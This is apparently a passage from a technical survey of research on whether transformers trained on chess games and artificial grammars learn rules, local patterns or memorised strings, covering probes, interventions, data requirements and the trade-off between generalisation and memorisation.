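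The boards crowded with knights also have a high baseline. Black has only a king, so White has almost no restrictions apart from not landing on its own pieces. If the numbers of knights and rooks are spread evenly over their ranges, each white knight shares the board with 12 other white pieces on average, spread over the remaining 63 squares. A program that moved a knight in a correct L-shape to another square on the board, without checking for a white piece there, would therefore make a legal move about 81% of the time. The model does better, at 90.2%, but still makes about half as many errors as the program.

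The results for extra pieces are more convincing because the positions come from real games and offer no such easy choice. But they do not show whether the model has one general rule or many local ones. A model with many local rules would also make mostly legal moves here, because a detector that checks whether a queen on d1 has a clear path to d4 works equally well with one queen on the board or three.

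All four illegal moves on the puzzles involved a pinned piece, one that cannot move because it shields its own king from attack. Of the 1,000 puzzles of the removed kinds, 342 contained a pinned piece, so the model made this mistake in about 1% of those 342. To recognise a pin, the model has to combine the positions of at least three pieces. Toshniwal and colleagues had found that leaving the king in check was among the slowest errors to disappear as training data grew.

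Scores of 100% on 1,000 positions also don't rule out rare errors. In full games of ordinary chess, 99.92% of the model's moves were legal. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that promoted pawns may explain the illegal moves, since 0.29% of the boards in these games were of the kinds removed from training. But if the model erred on those boards about as often as in the test with extra pieces, they would account for only about a tenth of the illegal moves. The rest must have come from familiar kinds of board, unless the positions with promoted pawns in these games were much harder than those in the test.

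The model's skill transferred less well to unfamiliar positions than its ability to make legal moves. It agreed with Stockfish on 56% of familiar game positions but on only about 30% of those with extra pieces. Agreement was lower still on the shuffled starting positions, but many first moves there are about equally good, and 89% of the model's choices in Chess960 were among Stockfish's top ten. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the model scored 61% in ordinary chess and 36% in Chess960. In Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, 96% of its moves were legal, but it scored only 15% against a version of Stockfish adapted to variants.

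### Errors per move and errors per game

Balogh and Jelasity report the share of games that contain a failure, while Mészáros and colleagues report the share of single moves that are legal. If a model makes a legal move with probability q each time, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one illegal move in n moves is

1 − qⁿ

If each move is legal with probability q = 0.97, independently of the others, the chance of at least one illegal move in n = 30 moves is about 60%. A model with this accuracy would therefore break the rules in most games if it faced positions unlike its training games throughout. With q = 0.9998, the best figure in Balogh and Jelasity's test games, the chance is 0.6%. Real errors are probably not independent, because an unusual feature such as a third queen stays on the board for many moves. Errors would then cluster in some games, and fewer games would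 contain one.

A failure rate per game can also be converted to a failure rate per move. The next-token model trained on ten million random games failed in 97% of games against the original steering opponent. These games lasted 51.5 moves on average after the opening, and the model made half of those moves. It failed about once in every 26 of its own moves, so roughly 96% of its moves were acceptable even under attack. On most of the unfamiliar boards, between 96% and 98% of the moves made by Mészáros and colleagues' model were legal. A model that fails in nearly every game can therefore have about the same error rate per move as one that almost always moves legally.

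However, Mészáros and colleagues sampled their test positions without regard to how the model would respond, whereas the steering opponent picks positions where the model is about to err. The same random-game model made only 0.14% of its moves illegally in ordinary test games, so steering multiplied its error rate by more than 25. An average over sampled positions is a poor guide to the worst position an opponent can find. Mészáros and colleagues did not search for such positions, but the steering method would work on their model too, because it needs only a model's output probabilities.

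The models also have different tasks. Balogh and Jelasity's models have to work out the board from the moves before they can apply the rules, whereas Mészáros and colleagues' model is given the board. Its illegal moves therefore cannot come from losing track of a piece during a long game. They occur mostly in unfamiliar positions, and they show that a network can misapply the rules even when it is given an accurate board.

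The source of the errors is less clear for the models that read moves. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the illegal moves into types. Moving a piece that does not exist, or that belongs to the opponent, clearly points to a wrong board. But the two most common types could come from either a wrong board or a misapplied rule. One is trying to move a piece that is blocked or otherwise unable to move, and the other is a mixed group that includes jumping over pieces and castling illegally. The steering opponent caused these ambiguous errors more often than the weaker opponents did.

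Balogh and Jelasity separated some explanations by changing one thing while keeping the model the same. The model failed more often when the opponent chose moves adversarially, and also when the opening was unfamiliar. Comparing models trained on different amounts of similar data showed that more games help. It is still unknown whether receiving the board makes a model more reliable, because the two studies also differ in model size, training target and choice of test positions. Testing this would require training two similar networks on the same games, one given moves and the other given boards, and playing the steering opponent against both.

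### Whether the decoded board affects the move

If a model that reads moves does keep track of the board, its errors might come from the later step of applying the rules. Balogh and Jelasity go further and conclude that in most of their models the board that a probe decodes has "no causal role" in the next prediction. They give four pieces of evidence:

- An opponent that chose its moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible did raise the probe's errors, but it was weaker than random play against all 12 models trained on random games. Against the Lichess next-token model it succeeded in about 6% of games, compared with 11% for the random opponent.
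- Training a probe together with the network produced an almost perfect decoded board in the models with the most data, but the failure rates hardly changed.
- They calculated which change to the final activations would most improve the decoded board, and which would most improve the predicted token. The two directions were almost perpendicular.
- When the board-confusing opponent did force an illegal move from the Lichess next-token model, that move would have been legal on the decoded board in only 19% of cases. In the other cases the decoded board was accurate enough to rule the move out, but the model played it anyway.

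All of this evidence comes from the network's last layer. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, an earlier study, Karvonen (2024) intervened in the middle layers of chess models and got a different result. The models had 8 and 16 layers and were trained on the same collection of Lichess games, written in ordinary chess notation and read one character at a time. Linear probes correctly identified the contents of 99.1% of squares from the smaller model's activations and 99.6% from the larger one's, compared with about 75% for untrained models. The probes were most accurate around layer 6 of 8 and layer 12 of 16.

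Karvonen then deleted pieces from the model's internal representation of the board. He found a piece that the model was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations. He left the list of moves in the input unchanged. He then sampled five moves from the altered model in each of 5,000 positions and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece. Only about 41% of moves were legal without the intervention, mainly because the model often moved the missing piece. With the intervention, 90.4% were legal for the smaller model and 92.0% for the larger one.

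Besides discouraging the model from moving that pawn, the subtraction changed which other moves the model treated as available, as it should if the model uses the board. The higher score alone does not show this. Most other moves are legal whether or not the pawn is there, so discouraging the model from moving it would raise the score even if the model had no board. But in Karvonen's larger network, 92.0% of the altered model's moves were legal on the new board and only 85.4% were legal on the original one. At least 6.6% of the moves were therefore legal only because the piece was gone, for example because another piece moved onto its square. The unaltered model almost never made moves that were illegal on the original board.

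Karvonen also repeated the experiment on the smaller network, changing one layer at a time:

| Layer changed | Legal moves on the altered board |
|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 7.7% |
| Layer 2 | 23.0% |
| Layer 3 | 47.6% |
| Layer 4 | 73.4% |
| Layer 5 | 85.5% |
| Layer 6 | 77.2% |
| Layer 7 | 56.8% |
| Layer 8 | 42.5% |

The edit had almost no effect compared with the 41% baseline when made in the last layer, the one Balogh and Jelasity examined in their own models. Li and colleagues found the same when they changed only the final layers of Othello-GPT, and Chawla and colleagues note that in their own Othello networks a change to the last layer comes too late to redirect the earlier computation. By then the network may have already used the board to choose the move, and an accurate copy of the board may remain without affecting anything.

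This would also explain why the extra probe did not help. The network could satisfy the probe by storing the board in a part of the last layer that the output step does not use, much like the hypothetical network that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg described.

The probes also differ in their labels. Balogh and Jelasity labelled pieces as white or black, while Karvonen labelled them as belonging to the player to move or the opponent. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that linear probes of earlier chess models succeeded only with Karvonen's kind of label. Balogh and Jelasity's probes worked with white and black, classifying about 97% of squares correctly for the Lichess next-token model, or 92% when they left out correctly identified empty squares. But a network could encode pieces in both ways and use only one encoding to choose moves,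 so their probes may have found the one it doesn't use.

Balogh and Jelasity's evidence therefore supports the narrower conclusion that the white-and-black board in the last layer does not control the next move. Karvonen's interventions are better evidence about whether chess models use a board at all, and they suggest that the models do, at least in the middle layers and in ordinary positions. They do not show that the board controls the move in the positions where the steering opponent succeeds. In those positions, the board in the middle layers may be wrong, or it may be right but another pattern may override it. Deleting and restoring pieces in the middle layers just before a forced error would help distinguish these possibilities.

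## Nested structure in artificial grammars

In a nested language, the state a model has to track can grow, unlike a chess board, which stays the same size all game. Every opening bracket starts a phrase that a later bracket has to close, and the grammar doesn't limit how many phrases can be open at once. With two types of bracket, the state includes the order of the open phrases as well as their number, because the square bracket in "([" has to close before the round one. If these brackets nest at most d deep, there are 2^(d+1) − 1 states, which is 7 for a depth of 2 and about two million for a depth of 20.

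Brackets show where phrases begin and end. In other grammars, the same few symbols can belong to several different phrases, and only the rest of the string shows which is right. A parser, which works out how the rules generated a string, may therefore have to consider many ways of splitting it.

### A parser's table

Take a grammar with the symbols a and b, two kinds of phrase, P and Q, and four rules:

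- S → P Q (a complete string S is a P followed by a Q)
- P → a b
- P → P a
- Q → b a

Someone who reads the string "ababa" from left to right and closes each phrase as early as possible will take "ab" as the P. That leaves "aba", which is not a Q, so they will wrongly reject the string.

Dynamic programming avoids this kind of mistake by solving every small problem once, storing the answers and building larger answers from them. Here the small problems are the stretches of the string, and the parser records which phrases each stretch could be:

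| Length | Starting at symbol 1 | Starting at 2 | Starting at 3 | Starting at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ab: P | ba: Q | ab: P | ba: Q |
| 3 | aba: P | bab: none | aba: P | |
| 4 | abab: none | baba: none | | |
| 5 | ababa: S | | | |

The first row comes directly from the rules. For "aba", the parser tries the splits a + ba and ab + a, and the second works because a P followed by the symbol a is also a P. For the whole string it tries four splits, and only aba + ba gives a P followed by a Q. Three of the phrases in the table (the Q starting at symbol 2 and both Ps starting at symbol 3) are possible locally but are not in the correct parse. If we added the rule Q → a Q, the last three symbols could also be a Q, and the string would have two correct parses.

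The parser tries 20 splits for these five symbols and about 4.5 million for a string of 300, although there are roughly 10^176 ways to divide the longer string repeatedly in two.

A model that generates strings also has to determine which symbols can follow an unfinished string. For example, only a can follow "abab", because the second b must have started a Q. The inside-outside algorithm handles this with probabilities. Its inside pass fills in a table like the one above, and its outside pass uses the rest of the string to determine which of the possible phrases belong in the parse.

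### Seven layered grammars

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained transformers on languages that are hard to parse in this way. Each of their seven main grammars has a start symbol at the top, five levels of phrases below it and the visible symbols at the bottom. Each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down, so strings are between 64 and 729 symbols long. Half of the strings from the hardest grammar are between 191 and 302 symbols long.

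Five of the grammars have only three symbols at each level below the top, which makes them locally ambiguous. In one of them, "33" can be a complete phrase of one type or the start of "331", a phrase of another type. The other two grammars have up to 81 symbols at a level and are much easier, because neighbouring symbols are usually enough to identify the phrase they belong to.

The main models used the GPT-2 small architecture, with 86 million parameters. They trained on 4.9 billion tokens of freshly generated strings, without any information about phrases. The hardest grammar probably has more than 10^80 strings, so the models had almost no chance of seeing a test string in training. Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

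They then gave the models either no prompt or the first 50 symbols of a new string, and sampled the rest from the models' probabilities. They used dynamic programming to check whether each whole string followed the grammar, and a single wrong symbol among hundreds counted as a failure. Most strings were valid, although the standard GPT-2 did worse on the two hardest grammars.

A model could pass this test by repeating a small set of valid strings. To check for this, Allen-Zhu and Li used the birthday paradox, the fact that even a fairly small group will probably contain two people with the same birthday. They collected 20,000 valid strings from a model, which make about 200 million pairs. If the model could produce only ten million equally likely forms, about 20 pairs should match. For the hardest grammar they found no matches, even when they compared only the sequences of phrases at an intermediate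 level. They concluded that the model could produce at least 400 million distinct forms, several times its number of parameters. The estimate is rough, but it rules out the possibility that the model had memorised a small set of structures and varied only the details.

They also compared the models' probabilities with the true ones, which the grammar determines exactly. They measured the difference by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For the hardest grammar, the best model's divergence was 0.00043 per symbol, or about 0.11 over a string of 250 symbols. Because the true distribution produces only valid strings, the share of a model's strings that are valid must be at least e^(−D), where D is the divergence over a whole string. This lower bound is roughly 90% for the best model and about 32% for the standard GPT-2, whose divergence was 0.00455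 per symbol.

### Position encoding and the training task

The standard GPT-2 is given each symbol's absolute position in the sequence. Allen-Zhu and Li compared it with two modern designs, relative and rotary encoding, in which attention depends on the distance between symbols. They also built two deliberately weak models. In one, attention depends only on the distance between symbols, not on which symbols they are. In the other, attention is fixed before training, and each of the eight heads in a layer averages over a set number of recent symbols, ranging from 1 to 255 across the heads.

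| Model | Divergence, easiest of the five ambiguous grammars | Divergence, hardest grammar | Probe accuracy for the highest-level phrases, hardest grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 0.00008 | 0.00455 | 85.9% |
| Relative positions | 0.00011 | 0.00043 | 93.5% |
| Rotary positions | 0.00009 | 0.00060 | 94.2% |
| Attention by distance only | 0.00009 | 0.00093 | 93.9% |
| Fixed averages | 0.00004 | 0.00112 | 93.5% |

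All five models learned the easiest of these grammars well. On the hardest, relative encoding reduced the divergence to about a tenth of the standard model's, and even fixed averages did better than absolute positions. A phrase follows the same rules wherever it occurs in a string, but a model with absolute positions has to learn that from examples, which may explain why it does worse. In the version published in 2025, Allen-Zhu and Li call uniform attention "surprisingly effective" and say that it motivated their later work on network design.

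The training task also matters. DeBERTa, an encoder model, learns to fill in hidden symbols from the rest of the string. Using the same kind of probe as in the table's last column, Allen-Zhu and Li could read the lower levels of phrases from DeBERTa slightly better than from the generative models, but accuracy at the highest level was only 77.5%. They suggest that about 20 neighbouring symbols are usually enough to guess a hidden one, so training does little to make the model learn the largest phrases. By contrast, a generative model has to finish every phrase it has begun, including those that started hundreds of symbols earlier.

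### Reading the phrases from the activations

Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear probes to predict, for each symbol, which phrase contains it at each level and whether a phrase at that level ends there. Their first probe used the last layer's activations at every position in the string. For the hardest grammar, it identified the containing phrase with 92.9% to 100% accuracy in the model with relative positions, compared with 44.6% to 71.3% in an untrained network.

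The probes for phrase endings were 98.8% to 100% accurate, partly because endings are rare at high levels. At the highest level, a probe on the untrained network reached 99.4%, compared with 99.8% after training.

The first probe could have assembled the parse from information scattered across the string. A second probe read only the activations where a phrase ended, or those and their immediate neighbours, and still identified the phrase almost perfectly. So the network keeps information about a phrase near its last symbol. Probes can identify small phrases in earlier layers than large ones, and also earlier in training.

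Allen-Zhu and Li next examined attention. Because attention depends strongly on the distance between symbols, they subtracted the average for each distance. After this correction, there was still extra attention from the last symbol of a phrase to the last symbols of other phrases, especially the nearest ones.

They compare this to dynamic programming because a parser needs the same links. In the example above, the P covers symbols 1 to 3 and the Q covers symbols 4 and 5. Suppose a network keeps its information about the P at symbol 3 and about the Q at symbol 5. It has to combine the two to recognise that they form a complete string, and it can do this if symbol 5 attends to symbol 3. A similar link between phrases at different levels helps the network work out what can come next.

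### How far the comparison goes

The probes recover phrases that belong to the correct parse. They don't show that the network considers false candidates and rejects them, as a parser does. Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that a parser could do the calculation in an enormous number of orders, and that it is nearly impossible to identify which one a network follows. They claim only that the network visibly contains the stored phrases and the links between them, which the calculation needs in any order.

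The evidence for that claim is correlational. The experiments did not test whether replacing one phrase with another inside the network changes the continuation to match, so it is unclear whether the predictions depend on the phrases that the probes read. In Othello-GPT, interventions of this kind provided evidence that the model's predictions depend on its internal representation of the board.

The model with fixed averages has the same attention for every string, so it cannot direct attention from one phrase ending to another. Yet it learned the hardest grammar better than the standard GPT-2, and probes recovered the phrases from it about as well as from the best models. Its activations were also a third wider, which may have helped. Attention links between phrase endings are therefore not necessary for learning these grammars reasonably well. A network without them might still do something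 like dynamic programming, by using its feed-forward layers to pick out the information it needs from the averages, but its attention patterns would not be evidence of that.

The choice of grammars also makes a clear result more likely. In the main seven, every visible symbol is the same number of levels below the start, no symbol occurs at two levels, and most strings have a single correct parse. Allen-Zhu and Li tried 15 less regular grammars, and the models learned these almost perfectly too. In ten of them, many strings have several correct parses, so a probe has no single correct answer to recover. The researchers chose the other five because each sample string had only one parse, and the probes worked there too.

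None of the seven main grammars lets a phrase contain another phrase of its own type. The number of levels is fixed, so each language is finite, and in principle a finite automaton with an extremely large number of states could recognise it. The experiments show that a transformer can learn to handle severe local ambiguity over hundreds of symbols, but they cannot show whether it would handle one more level of nesting than its training data contained.

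### Local patterns first

Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, followed the model through training to see when it began to use larger phrases. The grammar has three levels of rules and eight symbols at each level, and each phrase has two or three parts. The model had to predict only the last symbol of each string. Parley tested it on strings in which every phrase has three parts, a structure found in one in 8,192 training strings.

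Training used 128 new strings per step, and the model had received about 33,000 examples of this shape by the last checkpoint, so Parley exaggerates when it describes the shape as practically unseen. But the shape has more than 10^16 possible strings, so memorising those examples would not help much.

The model's error fell in steps, and each level at which it paused matched a calculation from the grammar. At first the model used only the two symbols before the missing one. From these it could not tell whether the last three symbols formed one phrase or whether the last two did, with the symbol before them belonging to something else. In the notation of the paper, with v symbols per level and a fraction f of all possible pairs and triples allowed by the rules, the expected error is approximately

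ln(vf) + (1 − f) ln 2

With v = 8 and f = 1/4, this is about 1.21, equivalent to guessing among 3.4 equally likely symbols. The model then learned to recognise the phrase before the last three symbols. If that phrase is complete, the last three symbols are almost certainly a separate phrase, and the second term disappears. The model's uncertainty fell to a choice between two symbols. It dropped further as the model became able to use phrases at higher levels, and at each drop a linear probe could identify, for the first time, the phrase that the calculation required.

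In both the six-layer and twelve-layer trained models, the largest phrase became readable around the middle of the network. Prediction of the last symbol then improved gradually over the remaining layers. Parley compares the first half of the network to the inside pass and the second half to the outside pass.

When Parley instead trained on only strings with three-part phrases, the model needed only three layers, and each layer added one level of the grammar. With the mixed shapes, three-layer models never reached the best possible prediction, even when Parley made them wider and trained them for about ten million steps. This fits the idea that a model needs extra computation to rule out false phrases when strings are ambiguous. *How transformers learn structured data* (2024) had found a similar match between layers and levels in strings of fixed shape. Both studies examined what a network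 represents, and Parley's evidence comes only from probes.

Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), by contrast, found in *Unraveling Syntax* that their small transformers, which predicted every symbol of a string, improved on all parts of a grammar in parallel instead of mastering the simple parts first. The difference may come from the task, because a model that predicts only the last symbol has to use symbols from further back in the string for each new piece of information. Schulz and colleagues leave open how to reconcile the two patterns.

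### Removing the count of open brackets

Nishit Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, did intervene, although in a much simpler language. Its strings interleave several types of bracket, and each type needs to balance only with itself, so "([)]" is valid. The one-layer model learned to predict the set of legal next symbols perfectly on held-out strings of up to 50 symbols.

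Singh trained a linear probe to read how many brackets of one type were open, took the main direction w that the probe used, and removed it from the final activations h:

h′ = h − (w · h)w

The share of strings for which every prediction was correct fell to nearly zero. Removing random directions had no effect.

This shows that the output step uses the information in that direction, but not how the network counts. Singh changed the final activations and passed them directly to the output step. Whether a closing bracket is legal depends only on whether at least one bracket of that type is open, so a direction that carried only that information for each type might produce the same result. The language also requires only a separate count for each type, with no record of the order in which brackets opened, so it has no nested phrases of the kind that Allen-Zhu and Li studied.

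One could test their comparison by changing how a network represents a phrase's type at the phrase's last symbol, halfway through the layers, and then running the remaining layers. If the network parses the string, its continuation should change to one that the new phrase type allows.

### Nesting without a limit

Deep nesting might cause trouble even for a network that learns well. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020), Michael Hahn proved that self-attention cannot fully handle nested structure of unlimited length unless the number of layers or heads grows with the input. The attention weights in each head add up to one, so when they are spread over n symbols, changing one symbol changes the result by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/n. But changing one bracket can make a string of any length invalid.

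*Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, the source of the bracket grammar described earlier, gives a positive result for limited depth. If brackets nest at most D deep, a transformer with D + 1 layers can check them, and a two-layer transformer can generate them. The results are compatible because limiting the depth leaves finitely many states.

More computation can also remove the limit. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) shows that a transformer can recognise every context-free language if it can repeat its layers and has extra blank positions to work in. The number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of the string's length, because the network can work on many phrases at once.

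These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) constructs transformers for grammars of limited depth. It notes that its own results have this limitation and describes the gap between construction and training as a central problem for future work.

Training barely penalises a network for failing on deeply nested strings. Schulz and colleagues prove that a model's total divergence from a grammar is the sum of its divergences on the grammar's parts, each averaged over the contexts in which that part can begin. Rare contexts therefore contribute very little. If a grammar adds a level of nesting half the time, only about one string in a million reaches a depth of 20, so a model could fail on all of these strings with almost no effect on its average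 performance.

Their experiments fit this explanation. When they gave a small transformer longer and longer prefixes, it predicted the next part of the grammar equally well, but its predictions changed when the prefixes were deeply nested, even though the rules for that part are the same at every depth. Schulz and colleagues name the depth of recursion as the main difficulty even for models that otherwise perform well.

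### Prefixes that break the rules

A grammar doesn't define how to continue a string that is already invalid, so learning all the rules wouldn't necessarily teach a model to respond sensibly to a mistake. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by replacing each symbol in a 50-symbol prefix with a random one with 15% probability. They gave the model only the corrupted prefix and counted its continuation as correct if it would have completed the original.

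A model trained only on valid strings succeeded about 30% of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li then added mistakes to the training strings in three ways:

- Random replacement of individual symbols raised the success rate to about 79%.
- Random replacement of the smallest phrases raised it to about 82%.
- Replacing some of the smallest phrases according to a fixed scheme raised it to about 60%.

Adding mistakes to only a tenth of the training strings was enough to get most of the benefit.

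The higher rates depend on how the model chooses its symbols. When Allen-Zhu and Li favoured the most probable symbol at each step, the model usually recovered from corrupted prefixes. When they sampled from its unaltered probabilities, it continued valid prefixes mostly without mistakes but always made new mistakes after corrupted ones. They call this a "mode switch". A model that predicts well should behave this way, because a training string with early mistakes will probably contain more later. Training rewards the model for matching the data rather than for following the grammar, so it can predict both valid and corrupted strings well and still produce invalid ones.

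## Memorised strings, surface patterns and rules

A network can fit its training data by storing the strings, by learning surface patterns that agree with the rule on those strings, or by learning the rule itself. Which it does depends on how many strings it receives, what kinds they are and how long it trains. In some experiments, the outcome depends only on the random numbers used to start training.

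Researchers can tell whether a network has only memorised its training strings by testing it on new strings of the same kinds, as Li and colleagues did when they removed a quarter of Othello's game tree from the training data. To tell whether it relies on a surface pattern, they need cases where the pattern and the rule give different answers. A network may also learn a rule only case by case, as Othello-GPT seems to have done with lines of discs. Researchers can test for this by withholding one case, or one combination of familiar parts, from training.

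### How many examples a grammar takes

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, a family of artificial grammars simple enough that researchers can calculate how much data a network needs. Each grammar has L levels of hidden symbols above the visible tokens, with v different symbols at each level. Each hidden symbol has m rules, each of which replaces it with a sequence of s symbols from the level below. The researchers draw the rules at random and keep them fixed. No two symbols can produce the same sequence, so every string has only one parse.

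Take v = 16, m = 4, L = 3 and s = 2. The grammar starts from one of 16 symbols and replaces it with one of four pairs. It then replaces each symbol in that pair, and each symbol in the resulting pairs, which gives a string of eight tokens. If d = s^L is the length of a string, the number of strings in the language is

v · m^((d − 1)/(s − 1)) = 16 × 4^7 = 262,144

Only one in 16,384 random sequences of eight tokens is valid.

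Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, used this grammar to find out when a network stops copying. They trained diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from corrupted strings and generate new ones by starting from random tokens and cleaning them up step by step. Earlier theory predicts that the number of examples such a model needs grows as

P* ~ v · m^(L+1)

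which is 4,096 for this grammar, or one in 64 of all its strings. They trained models on 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 strings. At intervals they generated 1,024 strings from each model, and checked whether these were valid and whether they were copies of training strings.

With 1,024 or fewer examples, the models began to produce valid strings only when they began to copy. With 4,096 or more, over 85% of the generated strings were valid before copying began. The change could come anywhere between those sizes, since the researchers tested none in between. The formula predicts how the number of examples needed grows, not an exact threshold. The models had about 400 million parameters, far more than they needed to store any of these training sets, so a lack of room for memorising doesn't explain why the larger sets succeeded.

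A network can learn the grammar from a small share of its strings because the m sequences that a hidden symbol can produce are interchangeable. They therefore occur equally often alongside any other part of the string. With enough examples, a network can detect this, group the interchangeable sequences and treat each group as a single symbol. This shortens the string by a factor of s, and the network can repeat the process one level up.

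Depth affects how much data a network needs. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues trained networks to identify the symbol at the top of the hierarchy. Networks with only two layers had to train on a fixed share of all possible strings, which quickly becomes impossible as strings get longer. The number of strings that deep networks needed grew much more slowly, in proportion to m^L.

### Lower levels first

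A network with too little data to learn the whole grammar can still learn part of it. In another experiment, Favero and colleagues trained a model on only 1,024 examples from a grammar with five levels and three rules per symbol, which takes about 10,000 examples to learn in full. Learning the lowest ℓ levels should take about v · m^(ℓ+1) examples, which is 144 for the lowest level, 432 for the lowest two and about 1,300 for the lowest three. The model learned the lowest two levels, but its strings obeyed the fourth and fifth only once it had started copying.

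Before that point, the model produced short stretches that were correct but did not fit together. It would have scored well on a test limited to short stretches. It had not yet memorised its training strings. Two models trained on separate sets of strings gave almost the same predictions until they began copying, so what they had learned by then came from the grammar rather than the particular strings.

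Models that predict tokens show the same order. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) trained a transformer to predict the last token of each string. Its error fell in steps as the training set grew, and each step matched the lowest error possible from a longer stretch of the preceding tokens. Tokens further apart in the grammar's tree are less strongly correlated, so a network needs more data to distinguish their correlation from chance. A small training set therefore has much the same effect as a short context window. Cagnetta and Wyart found signs of this in real text too. When they trained transformers on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles, the error stopped falling at a training-set size that depended on how many preceding characters or words the model could use.

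Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, compared transformers with convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every stretch of the input. Let f be the share of all possible sequences of s symbols that the rules allow, which is m/v^(s−1), and let D be the number of links in the tree between a hidden symbol and the last token. The correlation between them stands out from the random variation in P examples when

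(1 − f) / (v · m^D) > 1 / P

For hidden symbols just above the visible tokens, D is 3 for the nearest one outside the last token's group, and rises by 2 for each further level of the tree separating the symbol from the last token. The transformer's requirement therefore grows as v · m^(2ℓ+1)/(1 − f). A convolutional network's requirement grows more slowly with ℓ, as v · m^(ℓ+2)/(1 − f). Once the network recognises a group of tokens near the end of the string, it can recognise the same group everywhere and then look for correlations with the hidden symbols instead of the tokens.

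For a grammar with four levels, 16 symbols per level and four rules per symbol, each producing a pair, the predictions are:

| Depth of structure learned, ℓ | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 examples | 1,400 examples |
| 2 | 22,000 | 5,500 |
| 3 | 350,000 | 22,000 |

Even 350,000 is tiny compared with the 17 billion strings in this language. With these settings, the theory predicts that a transformer needs four times as much data to halve the gap between its error and the best possible error, while a convolutional network needs only twice as much. The measured learning curves followed the predicted rates.

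To explain the difference, Cagnetta and colleagues trained a third type of network, with the same connections as the convolutional one but separate weights for each position. It kept pace with the convolutional network through the first two improvements, then slowed to about the transformer's rate. So most of the convolutional network's advantage at later stages comes from not having to relearn the same rule at each position. The need to relearn rules in this way may also help explain why Othello-GPT has separate neurons for identical captures in different rows, though the random hierarchy model is not a board game.

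The comparison favours the convolutional network, because the researchers matched its layers to the grammar's tree and gave the transformer attention layers without the usual feed-forward parts. It shows that building a correct assumption about the data into a network helps, but real languages do not have such regular trees.

Cagnetta and colleagues also tested what the transformer represented. They either changed a hidden symbol and everything it produced, or kept the symbol and changed only the tokens that expressed it. As the transformer learned each level, its activations came to respond strongly when the symbol changed but barely when only the tokens did. Storing strings, or fragments of them, would not explain that weak response to a change in tokens alone.

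All these strings have the same shape, so phrases always begin and end in the same places. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) extended the theory to grammars where the same tokens can belong to different phrases. They argue that correlations over longer distances resolve these local ambiguities, and their predictions held for transformers and convolutional networks.

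### Memorising after generalising, and before

What a network has learned also depends on how long it has trained. In Favero and colleagues' experiments, the time needed to learn the grammar depended on the grammar, while the time before the model began copying its training data grew in proportion to the size of the training set. With enough data, there was a long period when the model had learned the grammar but was not yet copying. They found the same delay before copying in diffusion models trained on images and on Wikipedia text. The same model could therefore appear to follow rules if tested during this period and to repeat memorised data if tested much later.

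In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) measured the two kinds of learning in transformers that predict the next token. Their language has 60 tokens in six categories of ten. A valid string contains one token from each of the categories A, B, C, D and E, in that order, with a token from category U before or after them. Of the 100,000 possible ABCDE sequences, the researchers used 50,000 for training and held back others for testing.

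They measured how many bits a model needs to encode a string, which is −log₂ of the probability it assigns to that string. A model that has learned nothing needs 6 log₂ 60 = 35.4 bits. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly but memorised none of the training strings needs log₂(2 × 10^6) = 20.9 bits. A model that averages fewer than 20.9 bits on its training strings must have memorised something about them.

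In all three models that Wang and colleagues compared, the figures for training strings and new strings fell together towards 20.9 bits. The smallest model, with one layer, stayed close to that level for a million training steps. In the larger models, the training strings then gradually became more probable and the new strings less probable. By the end, the largest model, with four layers, assigned nearly every training string a higher probability than nearly every new one. The larger models therefore learned the grammar before they memorised the training strings, with no clear boundary between the two stages.

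The order may be partly due to the language. The training set contains a million strings, so a model that had memorised it perfectly would still need log₂(10^6) = 19.9 bits for each. Learning the grammar saves more than 14 bits per string, and memorising could therefore save only one more. Each full string also appears only once during the first 7,800 steps. A language with weaker regularities and more repetition would make early memorisation more useful.

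A network can also memorise first and learn the rule later. In grokking, a network fits its training examples perfectly while still doing badly on new ones, and its accuracy on new examples rises only after much more training. Power and colleagues first described this in 2022, in networks learning simple arithmetic. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) reviews later research suggesting that different mechanisms compete inside the network during training, and that grokking requires a sufficiently large training set. Plausibly, the network memorises first when that reduces its error faster, then switches when further training favours a single solution that covers all the examples. A low score on new strings halfway through training is therefore weak evidence that a network will never learn the rule.

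### Storing exceptions alongside a rule

A single network can both memorise and learn rules, and some tasks require both. Forming the English past tense is an example, since "jumped" follows a rule and "went" does not. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) reduced such tasks to a problem they could analyse mathematically.

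Each input x in their model is a list of d random numbers, and its label is +1 or −1. For a share 1 − ε of the training examples, the label follows a rule,

y = sign(w* · x / √d)

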